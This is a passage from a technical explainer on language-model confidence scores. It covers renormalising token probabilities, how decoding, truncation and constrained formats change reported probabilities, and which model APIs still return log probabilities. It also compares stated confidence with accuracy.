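The paper calls the improvement from renormalising over the permitted labels consistent, but it was large only for some models. For the Gemma models, the raw probability was hardly better than guessing, and renormalising raised the AUROC by as much as 0.331. For GLM-4, it made almost no difference, and on BoolQ it slightly lowered the AUROC for both GLM-4 and the larger Qwen model. Renormalising cannot help much when a model already puts nearly all its probability on the permitted labels.

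The renormalised scores always add up to one, even if every answer on the list is wrong. If the model gives two listed answers probabilities of 0.010 and 0.001, the first gets a score of 0.91, although the model would write something else 99 percent of the time. Reporting the list's total probability, here 0.011, alongside the score would give readers a useful warning. In the Illinois example, "Chicago" at 0.27 and "Springfield" at 0.18 become 0.60 and 0.40, so the wrong answer now looks more likely than not.

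Options of different lengths cause another problem. Suppose the first tokens of two options each have a probability of 0.20. One option ends there, and the other has seven more tokens at 0.90 each. Multiplying each option's token probabilities gives 0.20 and 0.096, which renormalise to 0.68 and 0.32. Some of the gap may exist only because the longer option can be worded in other ways, which share its probability. Giving each option a one-token label, such as a letter, avoids this, but models can be biased towards certain letters or positions.

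### What can change the number before anyone sees it

A correction fitted to a model's original probabilities will be wrong for probabilities the decoder has changed, and software may report either kind. The decoder may have applied a sampling temperature, or truncated sampling, which drops the least probable tokens and rescales the rest. In the Illinois example, keeping only the tokens that make up the top 80 percent of the probability changes the values for "The", "Chicago" and "Spring" from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.625, 0.375 and zero.

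More elaborate decoding methods can produce scores that are no longer based on true probabilities. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared several methods on the same models. With one that adjusts token scores to favour factual answers, the average negative log-likelihood of Llama 2's trivia answers was about −1,721, although a true probability can't give a value below zero. The choice of method also affects how well scores rank outputs by quality. For translations by a post-trained Llama 3 8B, the prediction–rejection ratio was 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.48 with beam search, using the same quality measure.

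Constrained output formats, which force a model to write valid JSON or one of a few labels, set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescale the others at each step. This can give different results from renormalising the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose only two answers are allowed. Answer A has token probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and answer B has 0.20 and 0.90. The whole answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.18, so renormalising them gives B 0.86. Rescaling at each step instead gives A 0.60 and B 0.40, because the first tokens are rescaled to sum to one and each second token, now the only one allowed, gets a probability of one.

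Many services return only a few of the most probable tokens at each position. Xie and colleagues retrieved the top 20 and assigned the rest zero probability. If "Yes" is on the list and "No" is not, the renormalised score for "Yes" is exactly 1.0, even if its original probability was only 0.02. Temperature scaling also requires the missing tokens' scores, because very improbable tokens can together dominate the result at a high temperature, as in the example with 100,000 of them.

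### Which models still report token probabilities

As of late 2026, the leading commercial models often don't provide these probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for Claude's log probabilities. Most unsupported settings don't cause an error, so the missing numbers may be a developer's only sign that the request was ignored.

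Dong announced log probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. They still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash when J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models didn't return them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this was intended. An earlier thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes log probability requests to two of these models that had worked until that day, when any confidence threshold a developer had built on them would have stopped working.

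OpenAI's models differ in whether they return log probabilities. A user in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, can return the top 20. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI allowed log probabilities only with reasoning switched off. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message from other models in the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6, developers can switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the GPT-5.4 rule still applies, only GPT-6 Sol and Luna can return log probabilities. A developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that even with reasoning off, the list of log probabilities came back empty whenever the output had to follow a JSON format, the usual way to collect labels.

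Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have none of these restrictions. This is one reason so much research on token probabilities uses Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and why its results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

### Asking the model to state its confidence

A model whose token probabilities are hidden can still state its confidence as a number. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to do this on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while their accuracy averaged 79 percent.

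For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, Michael and colleagues also recorded the renormalised token probability of the answer. Stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE, and token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. But the models wrote out their reasoning first, which Michael and colleagues point out inflates the token probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show whether stated confidence is also better when models answer directly. The models often rounded their stated confidence to a multiple of 5 percent, which gave many answers the same score. Fewer than 1 percent of the token probabilities were multiples of 5 percent.

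Stated confidence needs recalibration too, and differences in question difficulty cause the same problem. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, GPT-4o was right 93 percent of the time and its stated confidence averaged 79 percent. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school admission test, it was right 36 percent of the time and its stated confidence averaged 86 percent. A correction fitted on the reading questions would raise the model's stated confidence, which was already 50 points too high on the puzzles.
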